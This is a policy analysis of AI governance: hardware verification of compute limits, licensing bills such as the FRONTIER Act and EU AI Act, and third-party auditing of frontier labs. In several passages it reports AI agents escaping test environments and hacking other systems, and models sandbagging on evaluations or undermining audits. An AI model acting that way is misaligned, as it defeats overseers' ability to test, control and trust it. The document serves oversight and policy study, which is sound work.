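Baker and colleagues, drawing on 18 expert interviews as well as the literature, describe six layers of verification. A full version of any one of them could verify compliance by itself, and several together would cover each other's mistakes. Their judgements of how ready the layers are vary a good deal:

| Layer | How it works | Readiness and main doubt |
|---|---|---|
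| Security features in chips | Chips log traces of their work for confidential analysis | Some features are already common, but technical problems and severe security problems remain, and owners may have to replace insecure chips |
| Network taps | Devices that both sides have vetted read the data passing between chips | Some versions could fit existing chips; the strongest need redesigned hardware |
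| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate the total work, and trusted chips check the declared part | Could fit existing chips, but has unsolved technical problems and probably needs separate trusted clusters |
| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations in confidence | Ready to use; depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents; depends on how well accomplices lie |
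| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, intercepted signals and cyber operations | Has precedents and may need no consent; third parties would struggle to check the findings |

The three layers that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could get around the three hardware layers until research makes substantial progress. Encouragingly, they found a plausible way to address every difficulty they identified, but much work remains to turn those ideas into devices that withstand attacks by hostile engineers.

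Some parts already exist, such as Confidential Computing on Nvidia's chips, which isolates a program so that the two sides can agree on what code runs without seeing each other's secrets. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought that minimal versions of this for testing models would be available soon, but that existing chips might not withstand attacks by a powerful state. Other parts had no settled design when Baker and colleagues wrote in July 2025. Their list of open tasks includes designing or finding suitable network taps, making tamper-proof enclosures for servers, and developing tests for code written to fool the re-run. It also includes developing a way to compare a finished chip with its published design, which matters when neither side trusts the other's supplier.

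The six layers are also not fully independent. Taps and sensors both need a trusted cluster for analysis, so a delay in building it would hold up both. Staff who are loyal enough not to report a violation are probably also willing to lie about it in an interview. If each layer missed half of all violations, independently of the rest, all six would miss one in 64. If taps and sensors always failed together, and staff reports and interviews did too, the six would miss one in 16.

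**Compute accounting** is the main use of the sensors. A verifier estimates how much work the chips could have done and subtracts the work that the owner declared:

possible work = chips × rated speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of a chip's rated speed that turns into useful arithmetic. For example, 1,000 H100s, each rated at about 2 × 10^15 FLOP a second on 8-bit numbers, could do 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP in 30 days (2.6 million seconds) at 50% utilisation. If the owner declares two permitted training runs of 8 × 10^23 FLOP each and 5 × 10^23 FLOP of work answering customers' queries, the total is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. The unexplained 0.5 × 10^24 FLOP is too little for a forbidden run, which needs 10^24.

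If the engineers were better than the verifier thought and reached 65% utilisation, the chips could have done 3.4 × 10^24, and the unexplained part would grow to 1.3 × 10^24, more than enough for a forbidden run. At 40%, the owner has declared slightly more work than the chips could have performed. The verdict depends on whether utilisation was above or below about 60%, which the owner knows much better than the verifier does. Baker and colleagues list several open problems, including how to estimate a cluster's best achievable utilisation and expected power draw from outside.

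The declared work also needs checking, because an owner who exaggerates it makes the unexplained part look smaller. Re-running a sample of it on trusted chips is meant to provide that check. Scher and Thiergart call the trusted infrastructure this requires "a tall order", and nobody has said who would own it.

Accounting works much better for high limits than for low ones. Even in the favourable case, the unexplained half of 10^24 FLOP would be enough for about 50 runs at the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP.

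### Chips that nobody declared

Taps and sensors are only useful at sites the verifier knows about. Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centres, which they expect to be hard to detect. A developer may also be able to spread one training run across many small sites. Few companies make the chips, so a verifier could record each chip as it leaves the factory and monitor it from then on.

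This approach depends on accurate records of chips, and even small gaps matter. If factories have shipped ten million chips and the register accounts for 99% of them, the missing 100,000 could complete a forbidden run in less than three hours. Some of the missing chips will have broken, and others will be in warehouses or recorded incorrectly. An inspectorate would have to trace all of these to find the few that matter.

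A register that started with new chips would have much cleaner records, but it would miss every chip sold before it opened, including any already smuggled. Timed signals would help a little, because a chip that stopped responding would give a reason to investigate, although broken chips stop responding too. In September 2026 CSET was still recommending that a single organisation take responsibility for knowing where each chip belongs, so the register remains a proposal.

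Verifiers can only look for old and stolen chips through whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence, supplemented by satellite pictures and public records. A large hidden site is easier to find this way than a small one because it needs more workers, any of whom might talk. But the Oxford Martin School assumes as a precaution that developers will be able to train large models across scattered data centres with little loss of efficiency. If that is right, finding only the large sites would not be enough to rule out hidden training.

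### Two years, five years or now

In its July 2025 report the Oxford Martin School rated several kinds of agreement by whether states could verify them immediately, and whether they could after five years of serious effort:

| Example agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
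| Share AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate data-centre computation | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Most of the treaties depend on the fifth row. Limits on training runs are rules on data-centre computation, so by this assessment nobody can verify them yet. Making them verifiable would involve installing purpose-built verification hardware in data centres and building a data centre that both sides have verified, where they can run checks without exposing secrets. If serious effort had begun on the day of publication, the five years would end in July 2030.

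Other estimates are shorter. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that would sit beside each AI chip and compare the chip's memory with the declared work. They think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Two to five years is therefore a fair range for robust hardware if the work goes well, though some of the UN Scientific Advisory Board's experts doubt that it will. The shorter estimate covers one device and excludes the time to install it in every data centre. A government could delay installation by arguing about who made the device.

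MIRI argues that physical access can often substitute for the missing technology. Scher and Thiergart conclude that, with substantial political will, states could probably verify many AI agreements even if they had to do so very soon. This seems to contradict the Oxford Martin table because the two analyses start from different assumptions. The Oxford Martin School assumes that armies and spy agencies will use AI for secret work and that a treaty may have to cover that work too, so the treaty's checks must protect secrets. Scher and Thiergart assume that governments are frightened enough to grant physical access.

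Physical access is enough to verify compliance with some rules but not others. An inspector in the room can confirm that chips are present, and can use a power meter to confirm that they are off. Access also helps to enforce a rule that links between groups of chips must be slow. Scher and Thiergart think owners could install such links with minor changes to existing technology and without showing anyone their code. But an inspector can't tell what a rack is computing by standing next to it. To learn that without the new instruments, the inspector has to read the code, and the host has to accept the risk that the inspector steals it.

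The parties to a treaty signed next year could therefore verify compliance with a crude rule, such as "these chips stay off", much sooner than with a subtle one, such as "these chips may train small models and answer queries". The crude rule costs chip owners far more. Each year of work on the instruments would reduce that cost, and Scher and Thiergart want an early start on the items that take longest to develop, including the secure processors, the trusted data centres and chips that can answer queries but cannot train.

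## Licensing laws and the regulators they need

Chip monitoring can show, at best, how much computing a developer did. A licensing law requires the developer to convince a regulator that a model is safe enough to train, release or use before going ahead. The regulator doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous, but it needs staff who can understand the developer's evidence.

### How a licence would work

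Belfield sketches how licensing could grow out of milder rules. At first, developers would only have to notify the government before a large training run. Later they would submit a safety case like those nuclear plant operators already write, a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually the regulator would have to approve each run in advance, as regulators do for rocket launches, and then use independent tests to decide whether to allow release.

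A full licensing system has six steps:

| Step | What the developer does | Skill the regulator needs | Power the regulator needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Asks permission to train or release a model | Telling which models the rule covers | A binding definition, and penalties for going ahead without a licence |
| Evidence | Submits a safety case, test results and security plans | Noticing what is missing | Demanding documents and punishing false statements |
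| Examination | Opens the model and its records to examiners | Testing models and spotting weak tests | Access to unreleased models, logs and staff |
| Conditions | Accepts limits, such as who may use the model | Choosing limits that reduce the risk and that someone can check | Attaching and changing conditions |
| Renewal | Reports changes and reapplies | Judging when an update amounts to a new model | Setting expiry dates and reopening a licence early |
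| Revocation | Stops using the model, or appeals | Explaining the danger quickly to a judge | Suspending a model before the hearing |

Lawyers and clerks could handle most of the application step, but examining the model is much harder. Suppose a developer reports that its model answered only 12% of a set of dangerous questions about viruses. The examiner has to determine whether a better prompt or a week of extra training would have raised that to 60%, and whether the model recognised the test and held back. Many of the people who can judge this are employed by the companies that would be applying for licences.

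The effect of revoking a licence depends on how the developer released the model. A company that runs a model on its own servers can switch it off. If the company has published the weights, other people's copies will keep working whatever the regulator decides, so the examination before an open release has to be right the first time.

The amount of work matters as much as its difficulty. Belfield assumed that a few companies would each do one or two frontier training runs a year. If one examination takes ten specialists eight weeks, and each specialist works 44 weeks a year, the regulator would need about 18 specialists to examine two models a year from each of five companies. It would need about 109 if each company submitted a new version every month.

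### What became of the 2023 proposals

In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that industry self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. They proposed safety standards, registration and reporting, and listed licences for frontier models as one way to enforce the standards. That September, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent oversight body would license companies building the most advanced general-purpose models and could audit applicants.

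Congress enacted neither idea. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In September 2025, Blumenthal and Hawley introduced a bill that would put advanced models through an evaluation programme at the Department of Energy instead of licensing them. A year later they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

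### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act doesn't require developers of general-purpose models to have a licence. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce the model's most serious risks, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission therefore has most of the powers a licensing regulator would need, but it can't refuse permission in advance.

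The work falls to the Commission's AI Office. In 2025 the Commission said the Office had more than 125 staff, but they included people who fund research and promote the use of AI, and only one of the five units the Commission set up in 2024 was devoted to AI safety. The Office could examine ten models a year if it could hire the right 18 people, but examining sixty would take nearly all its staff.

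The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as December 2026, according to a Reuters story citing a Bloomberg report. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The investigations would be the first real test of the Commission's new powers. Investigators would have to reconstruct what the agents did from the companies' own logs and judge whether the companies should have contained them better. The AI Act may also limit the investigations, because it exempts much of the research and testing done before a model goes on the market.

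The part of the Act that most resembles licensing covers "high-risk" systems, such as AI in medical devices or software that identifies people by their faces. Some of these need a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that a national government has designated to examine products. Certificates last at most four or five years, and the notified body can suspend or withdraw them. The legal framework is nearly complete, but there have been too few notified bodies and no agreed technical standards for them to apply. Europe's standards organisations missed a 2025 deadline for writing those standards.

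Most of the EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products a year later. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the first group to as late as December 2027 and the second to as late as August 2028. The two to three years that EU lawmakers had allowed for preparation proved too short, even though Europe has decades of experience with product testing. An examiner of frontier models would have much less experience to draw on.

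### The FRONTIER Act

The main US federal bill is the House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. It would license the people who check AI developers but only require the developers themselves to register. A company with revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would file its name, addresses, main owners and contacts, and pay a fee. The penalty for failing to register would be $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which such a company could easily afford.

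The heavier duties would apply to companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. Each company would have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO) to judge whether its precautions against catastrophe are adequate. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs. An IVO would see unredacted records, report at least every six months, and alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent catastrophic risk.

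The Secretary could then suspend the model, even if the company used it only internally. A provisional order would take effect when the company received it and last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. Violations would carry penalties of up to $10 million a day, and wilful ones could lead to prison terms.

Some of the bill's drafting is good. The bill counts the original training run and later fine-tuning together towards its threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by splitting a run in two. An emergency order suspending a model also covers later models trained substantially on that model's outputs.

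Supporters of licensing verifiers like that it keeps technical detail out of the statute. King argues in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* that this lets the rules change as models and best practices change. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, expects competing verifiers to improve their methods, and the government to revoke a verifier's licence when its work proves inadequate.

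Licensing independent verification organisations (IVOs) only moves the hardest judgement to a different office. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that every element of an applicant's plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses reach an acceptable standard. The bill defines that standard as precautions good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. To make that finding honestly, an official would need to understand model testing about as well as the applicant does. To revoke a licence because a verified model turned out to be unsafe, the office would also need some way to learn this without relying on the IVO. The bill would help a little by letting the Under Secretary order extra assessments to reproduce an IVO's findings and convene expert panels.

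The bill gives very little detail about who would do this work. According to *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a single line in the definitions creates the Under Secretary. The bill authorises no budget and gives the office no special power to hire experts at higher pay. Obernolte's earlier draft, released in June, authorised $100 million a year for three years. It would have had the existing Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) license the verifiers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

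Fees could not cover the shortfall, because the bill limits them to the cost of running the developer register. Yet $100 million is only 3% of the annual AI spending at which a company counts as very large.

The new office would have 180 days to write the rules for developers' safety plans, for licensing IVOs and for deciding which changes to a model need a new report, and it would need an Under Secretary and staff before it could start.

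The sponsors evidently foresaw a shortage of verifiers. They asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on whether licensed IVOs can meet demand. They also delayed the duty to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one that can take a client. If Congress passed the bill on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 30 June. If the rules were on time and the first licence took another three months, very large developers would have until the end of September 2028 to hire an IVO, and its first report might not arrive until March 2029.

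That is 27 months if everything goes to plan, and the bill sets no deadline for the first licence. If the office never granted one, the duty to hire an IVO would never begin. The Secretary would have emergency powers from the first day, but the government would depend mostly on the developers to report a danger.

States could not fill the gap, because the bill would stop them from imposing their own auditing, transparency and incident-reporting duties on developers. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan lists laws in California, New York and Illinois as examples of what the ban targets. The ban has no delayed start, so it would apply from enactment, about two years before the federal checks meant to replace state ones.

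The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a model as capable as one that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 3 × 10^25 a year later and fall outside the law. The leading companies would still be covered, since they keep training larger models, but companies a year or two behind them might not be.

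### Anthropic's draft and the Senate

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department but wouldn't need a licence, and labs could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

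*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that under the bill, evaluators could certify themselves and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Evaluators could start work without waiting for a licensing office, which would save months or years, but nobody could reject a bad one.

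The draft would also make it harder to stop a model. The government could block one only for a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The Commerce Department would have to make its case to a federal court, which would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm of blocking the model but, as Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out, not the harm of leaving it in use.

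A department that has to win such a case needs its own technical witnesses, so in an emergency the government would need more expertise under Anthropic's draft than under a licensing law, but would have fewer ways to acquire it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, thinks an evaluator chosen by the lab would probably be the government's only source of information from inside it. He wants the government to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it afterwards.

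Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He compared the proposed procedure to the way courts handle urgent workplace dangers. He also conceded that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power, and said Anthropic would make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators. The concern about abuse is fair, since a Secretary who could suspend any model might use the threat for political retaliation. The FRONTIER Act addresses this by giving the company a hearing within weeks, where the Secretary must justify the order.

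Anthropic had taken a tougher position in June, when it called for governments to be able to block models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, with penalties tied to global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Its threshold then was 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's. Hashim also considers the leaked draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research.

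The Senate has also made little progress. On 29 September 2026 Mark Warner, a Democrat, asked it to pass his Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, which would make safety reviews mandatory, by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, a Republican, objected, according to Warner's office (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Earlier that month a Republican bill, John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act, had failed under the same procedure, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). We can't tell from either attempt how many senators support the bills.

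Cruz was working on his own bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the majority leader, John Thune. Sources told Gold that it was the only one with a chance before 2027 (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) described a draft by Senate negotiators that would also impose a duty of care on AI companies. But by 29 September the bipartisan talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). In the House, the FRONTIER Act was still before the Energy and Commerce Committee that month (LegiScan, *US HB9925*).

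### License first, or build the regulator first?

The best reason to pass a licensing law before the regulator is ready is that the regulator may never be ready otherwise. Few people will train as examiners of frontier models while no law requires examinations, and an office with no legal access to the labs cannot learn much about their unreleased models. Belfield expects regulators, once they exist, to create pressure to close loopholes. Waiting could also mean missing the political opportunity. Scott Peters, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, warned in the press release *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that the window to get AI policy right is closing.

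China offers some evidence that a government can quickly start vetting AI services. Since August 2023 it has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before they launch generative AI services to the public, and its regulator has cleared hundreds. But the assessment deals largely with content the state forbids, which examiners can test for with long lists of questions, and nobody has a comparable list for testing whether a model would resist being shut down.

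The opposing argument is that an understaffed regulator would begin by delaying every application and end up approving them all. An office with 18 specialists could examine about ten models a year. If it received sixty in its first year, it would finish the year with fifty unexamined models, a five-year backlog. No government would make its leading companies wait that long. To examine all sixty in a year, the office would have to cut each examination from 80 person-weeks to about 13, and it would probably cut the difficult tests first because they take longest.

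A hurried approval may be worse than none, because it reassures the public and gives the company something to cite in its defence after an accident. The FRONTIER Act would go further for verifiers by protecting licensed IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except in cases of wilful misconduct. That protection might persuade cautious firms to enter the market, but the threat of losing a licence would then have to be the main thing keeping them honest, and only a competent licensing office could make that threat credible.

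Much of the disagreement is about what happens before the regulator exists. If the law forbids unlicensed models from the start, delay hurts developers, who have the money and the motive to press for a bigger office. Under the FRONTIER Act, delay hurts the public, because developers carry on as before until IVOs exist. A backstop would change that. For example, if the Under Secretary had licensed no IVO within a year, the law could have CAISI do the assessments until someone else could, though CAISI would also need more money and people.

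Funding is the easier problem to fix. The US Food and Drug Administration had long queues of drug applications until Congress let it charge applicants fees in 1992 and spend them on reviewers. The companies that the FRONTIER Act covers could pay for their own examiners many times over, and Congress could let the office collect fees before the first application arrives.

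## Outside auditors for AI companies

Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers could not start work until Congress passed the bill and a new office licensed them. AI companies can already hire private auditors, and six have promised to do so by the end of 2026.

The promise is part of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page text that President Trump and six executives signed on 29 September 2026. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) The executives represent Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft and Amazon are not among the companies. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes four layers that a company training frontier models should have. Internal controls monitor what the models can do and how they behave, and an internal team checks that the controls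 work. An independent "external auditor or evaluator" also assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. Each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a roadmap for its technical controls by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, each should have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The pledges are voluntary and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Trump called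 the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

The auditor arrives up to a month before the standards are ready, and the board committee may meet only 31 days after the hiring deadline. Brundage and colleagues, whose January 2026 paper is the most detailed plan for such audits, think even a basic audit takes a few weeks and a more thorough one takes months. A company that hires at the last minute will probably review its compliance without a finished audit. An auditor hired early could insist on testable standards, but would then be auditing compliance with rules it had helped to write.

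### The auditors hired so far

Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture for third-party safety evaluations in September, before it signed the accord. Chen (2026), in *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*, called this the first step in chief executive Dario Amodei's plan to slow down AI development. In October Anthropic began giving a team from the non-profit METR the kind of access to its systems that an employee has. METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face, which hosts open AI models. Anthropic says evaluators need expertise in frontier models and shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate.

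An outsider judging these arrangements would also want to know what the fees are, who can end the contracts, and whether Anthropic can delay or edit a report. Abdullahi (2026) asks how independent such oversight is in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*.

OpenAI is also embedding outside evaluators, according to The Business Index's *AI Safety Auditing Is Becoming Big Business* (2026), which notes that the labs pay these evaluators. In January, Brundage and colleagues found that Google DeepMind often mentioned outside assessments without naming who did them, and that Meta and xAI used such assessments less consistently than OpenAI and Anthropic. The December deadline is therefore a bigger change for some signatories than for others.

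### Scope and standard

In the September text, the auditor assesses whether the company's controls work. The December statement gives the auditor the job "to monitor model safety", which is much broader because a model could be dangerous in ways that the company's controls don't cover, even if they all work.

An audit's scope must also specify which models it covers. Companies run many versions at once, including internal research models and tools with wider permissions than the public product. An audit can therefore accurately report no problems in the best-behaved model while missing problems in others, which Brundage and colleagues call portfolio blindness. An audit of the released products alone could have missed the agents that got out of test environments at Anthropic and OpenAI. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and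 how it makes decisions.

Auditors also need a standard to judge against. Accountants check a company's books against detailed accounting rules, but Brundage and colleagues found no generally accepted criteria for frontier AI that were specific enough to use. Auditors must therefore rely mostly on the company's own safety policy, and these policies often set a very high bar for unacceptable risk and make vague claims about safeguards. An auditor would struggle to assess a promise to "apply appropriate safeguards", but could check the logs if the company promised that a person would review any unauthorised internet access within an hour.

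The standards due on 31 January under the accord are internal, so each company could set its own. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and these meetings could eventually produce a common set.

Standards for the auditors' own conduct are further along. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations founded in December 2025, has published AEF-1, a first standard that covers independence, access, limits on publication and conflicts of interest. AEF-1 helps readers judge how an evaluator worked, but it does not define how safe a company must be.

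### Access and tests

At the start of 2026, most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. A few could query a model before its release, usually for no more than a few weeks and sometimes only for days. They rarely or never saw training data, the model's internal workings or even basic documentation of its training. METR's access at Anthropic is much better. It resembles that of the resident inspectors at US nuclear plants, whom Brundage and colleagues suggest as an example for continuous monitoring. But METR's access is like an ordinary employee's, so it can't see everything in the company or demand to.

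Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them can train its next model on them. But an auditor who tests a model through the company's servers normally has to send the questions in readable form. In August 2026 Andrew Trask of OpenMined, a non-profit, and his co-authors reported a pilot in which AVERI, the non-profit where Brundage works, tested Google's Gemini on prompts that Google never saw, while Google kept its own code and model hidden. The method relied on hardware attestation, in which a chip gives signed proof of what program it is running. As recently as January, researchers had tried this approach only on small models. According to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the pilot could not verify everything, and the testers still had to trust Google for part of the process.

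With enough access, an auditor can re-run a sample of the company's tests to confirm that they happened as described. Finding what the company missed is much harder. A model may be capable of worse behaviour than testers find, and outside auditors usually have a fraction of the company's staff and computing power. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

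A model may also recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. In January, Brundage and colleagues thought it would be at least a few months before AI systems could plan in very sophisticated ways to undermine an audit, so an auditor who starts work in January 2027 can't assume they still lack this ability.

Even a sound audit result goes out of date, because a company can connect a model to a new tool or relax a filter in an afternoon. Brundage and colleagues therefore want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when the conditions they were based on change.

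### Four levels of assurance

A financial auditor's opinion comes with a known degree of confidence, such as "reasonable assurance", but AI audits have no agreed equivalent. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The readiness dates are their estimates from January 2026, and they describe the costs as very uncertain.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What it can catch | What it would miss | Readiness and cost |
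|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of one system and a little internal information, for weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Undisclosed systems and any deliberate concealment | Feasible now; $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | A partial view inside key systems, compute records, internal documents and staff interviews, for months | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment; $1 million or more |
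| AAL-3, high | Full access to all models, and authority to examine any decision, over several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Collusion between several parties; tampered hardware | Possibly early 2027; several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Tamper-evident logs, unannounced inspections and several independent teams, continuously | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027; several million dollars a year |

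The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It counts METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage risk among the first AAL-1 audits. Its dates for the top two levels assumed that significant investment would begin soon. It suggests that a deal between the United States and China might need AAL-4.

Auditors at the two lower levels assume that the company isn't lying. An AAL-1 auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value, and an AAL-2 auditor assumes that the areas it samples are typical of the rest. These audits would help catch carelessness, which is probably the more common problem. But much of the public worry is that AI companies might hide something, and the audits available by the accord's deadline are not designed to detect this.

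For AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues require that someone other than the audited company pay the auditor. Audits cannot reach that level while the signatories pay their own auditors, even if the auditors get deeper access.

### Publication and consequences

Brundage and colleagues would send the full report to the company's board and senior executives, and sometimes to regulators. The public would get a summary that the auditor had confirmed was fair. This summary should state the assurance level prominently. Many people believe that a clean financial audit rules out fraud, although auditors promise much less, and a headline saying that an AI company had "passed its safety audit" would mislead people in the same way. METR's plan to publish its results at Anthropic matters because until recently most evaluators worked under confidential contracts that gave the company considerable influence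 over what they published.

If the auditor finds a problem, the accord makes the board committee responsible for getting the company to fix it. The company's own directors decide what the finding means and how urgent it is. Independent directors can put real pressure on a chief executive, but no outsider can force them to.

The nearest thing to an outside enforcer is the administration's Super Intelligence Force, a task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It adopted its charter in October. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force told the labs to disclose incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The accord sets no penalty for such a failure.

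State law has a little more force. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to hire an outside auditor every year. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53. Since January 2026 it has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and report how far outside evaluators were involved in testing a new model. A company could comply by reporting that it used no outside evaluators. But the law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk, and the state can seek up to $1 million for a violation, so an auditor's report could become evidence of a violation.

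New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar and is due to take effect in January 2027. It also sets up an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Brundage and colleagues observe that existing rules generally require companies to have safety policies but set few standards for what those policies contain. Auditors checking compliance with either law would therefore be checking the company against its own policies. The FRONTIER Act would override both laws.

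### A few hundred people

Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. When they wrote, METR had between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, but a company can't hire a government institute as its auditor. The AI Evaluator Forum had eight founding members, all in the United States or Britain.

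This may be enough for the accord. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year, a $1 million AAL-2 audit pays for four years of one specialist's work, and auditing all six companies would take 24 specialist-years. If AAL-3 cost $5 million a year per company, the six would need 120 specialists, a large share of the field. The labs pay such people far more than $250,000, so the same money might hire fewer. Brundage and colleagues similarly conclude that the field could probably cover most developers at the lower levels but couldn't immediately meet universal demand for the highest.

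People who can audit a company's controls are much easier to find. Accounting and security firms already do SOC 2 examinations, which assess how a service company protects its customers' data. The AICPA (the accountants' professional body) and a startup called AIUC now offer a SOC 2 examination combined with quarterly technical tests of AI agents. If the accord means only checking that the controls operate, these firms could do much of the auditing. Model specialists would have to judge whether the controls are the right ones, and few firms have both kinds of expertise.

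Brundage and colleagues suggest that teams of specialists work under a lead auditor. They also suggest training academics, many of whom already have the technical skills and could use the extra income.

A shortage of auditors can also give companies a legal excuse to avoid outside audits. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI requires signatories to use independent evaluators if they can find qualified ones. A company that dislikes audits therefore has little reason to help the profession grow.

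### The company pays the auditor

Financial auditing has had the same problem for a century. The best-known failure is Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned $25 million a year from Enron for the audit and another $27 million for consulting. Objecting to the accounts would have put both fees at risk, and Andersen had helped design some of the systems it audited.

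Accenture's position at Anthropic is similar in some ways. In December 2025 the two companies announced a partnership to bring Anthropic's models to Accenture's corporate clients, so Accenture has a business reason to want those models to look safe. But Accenture is so large that Anthropic's audit fee can hardly matter to it, whereas a small non-profit could come to depend on one big contract.

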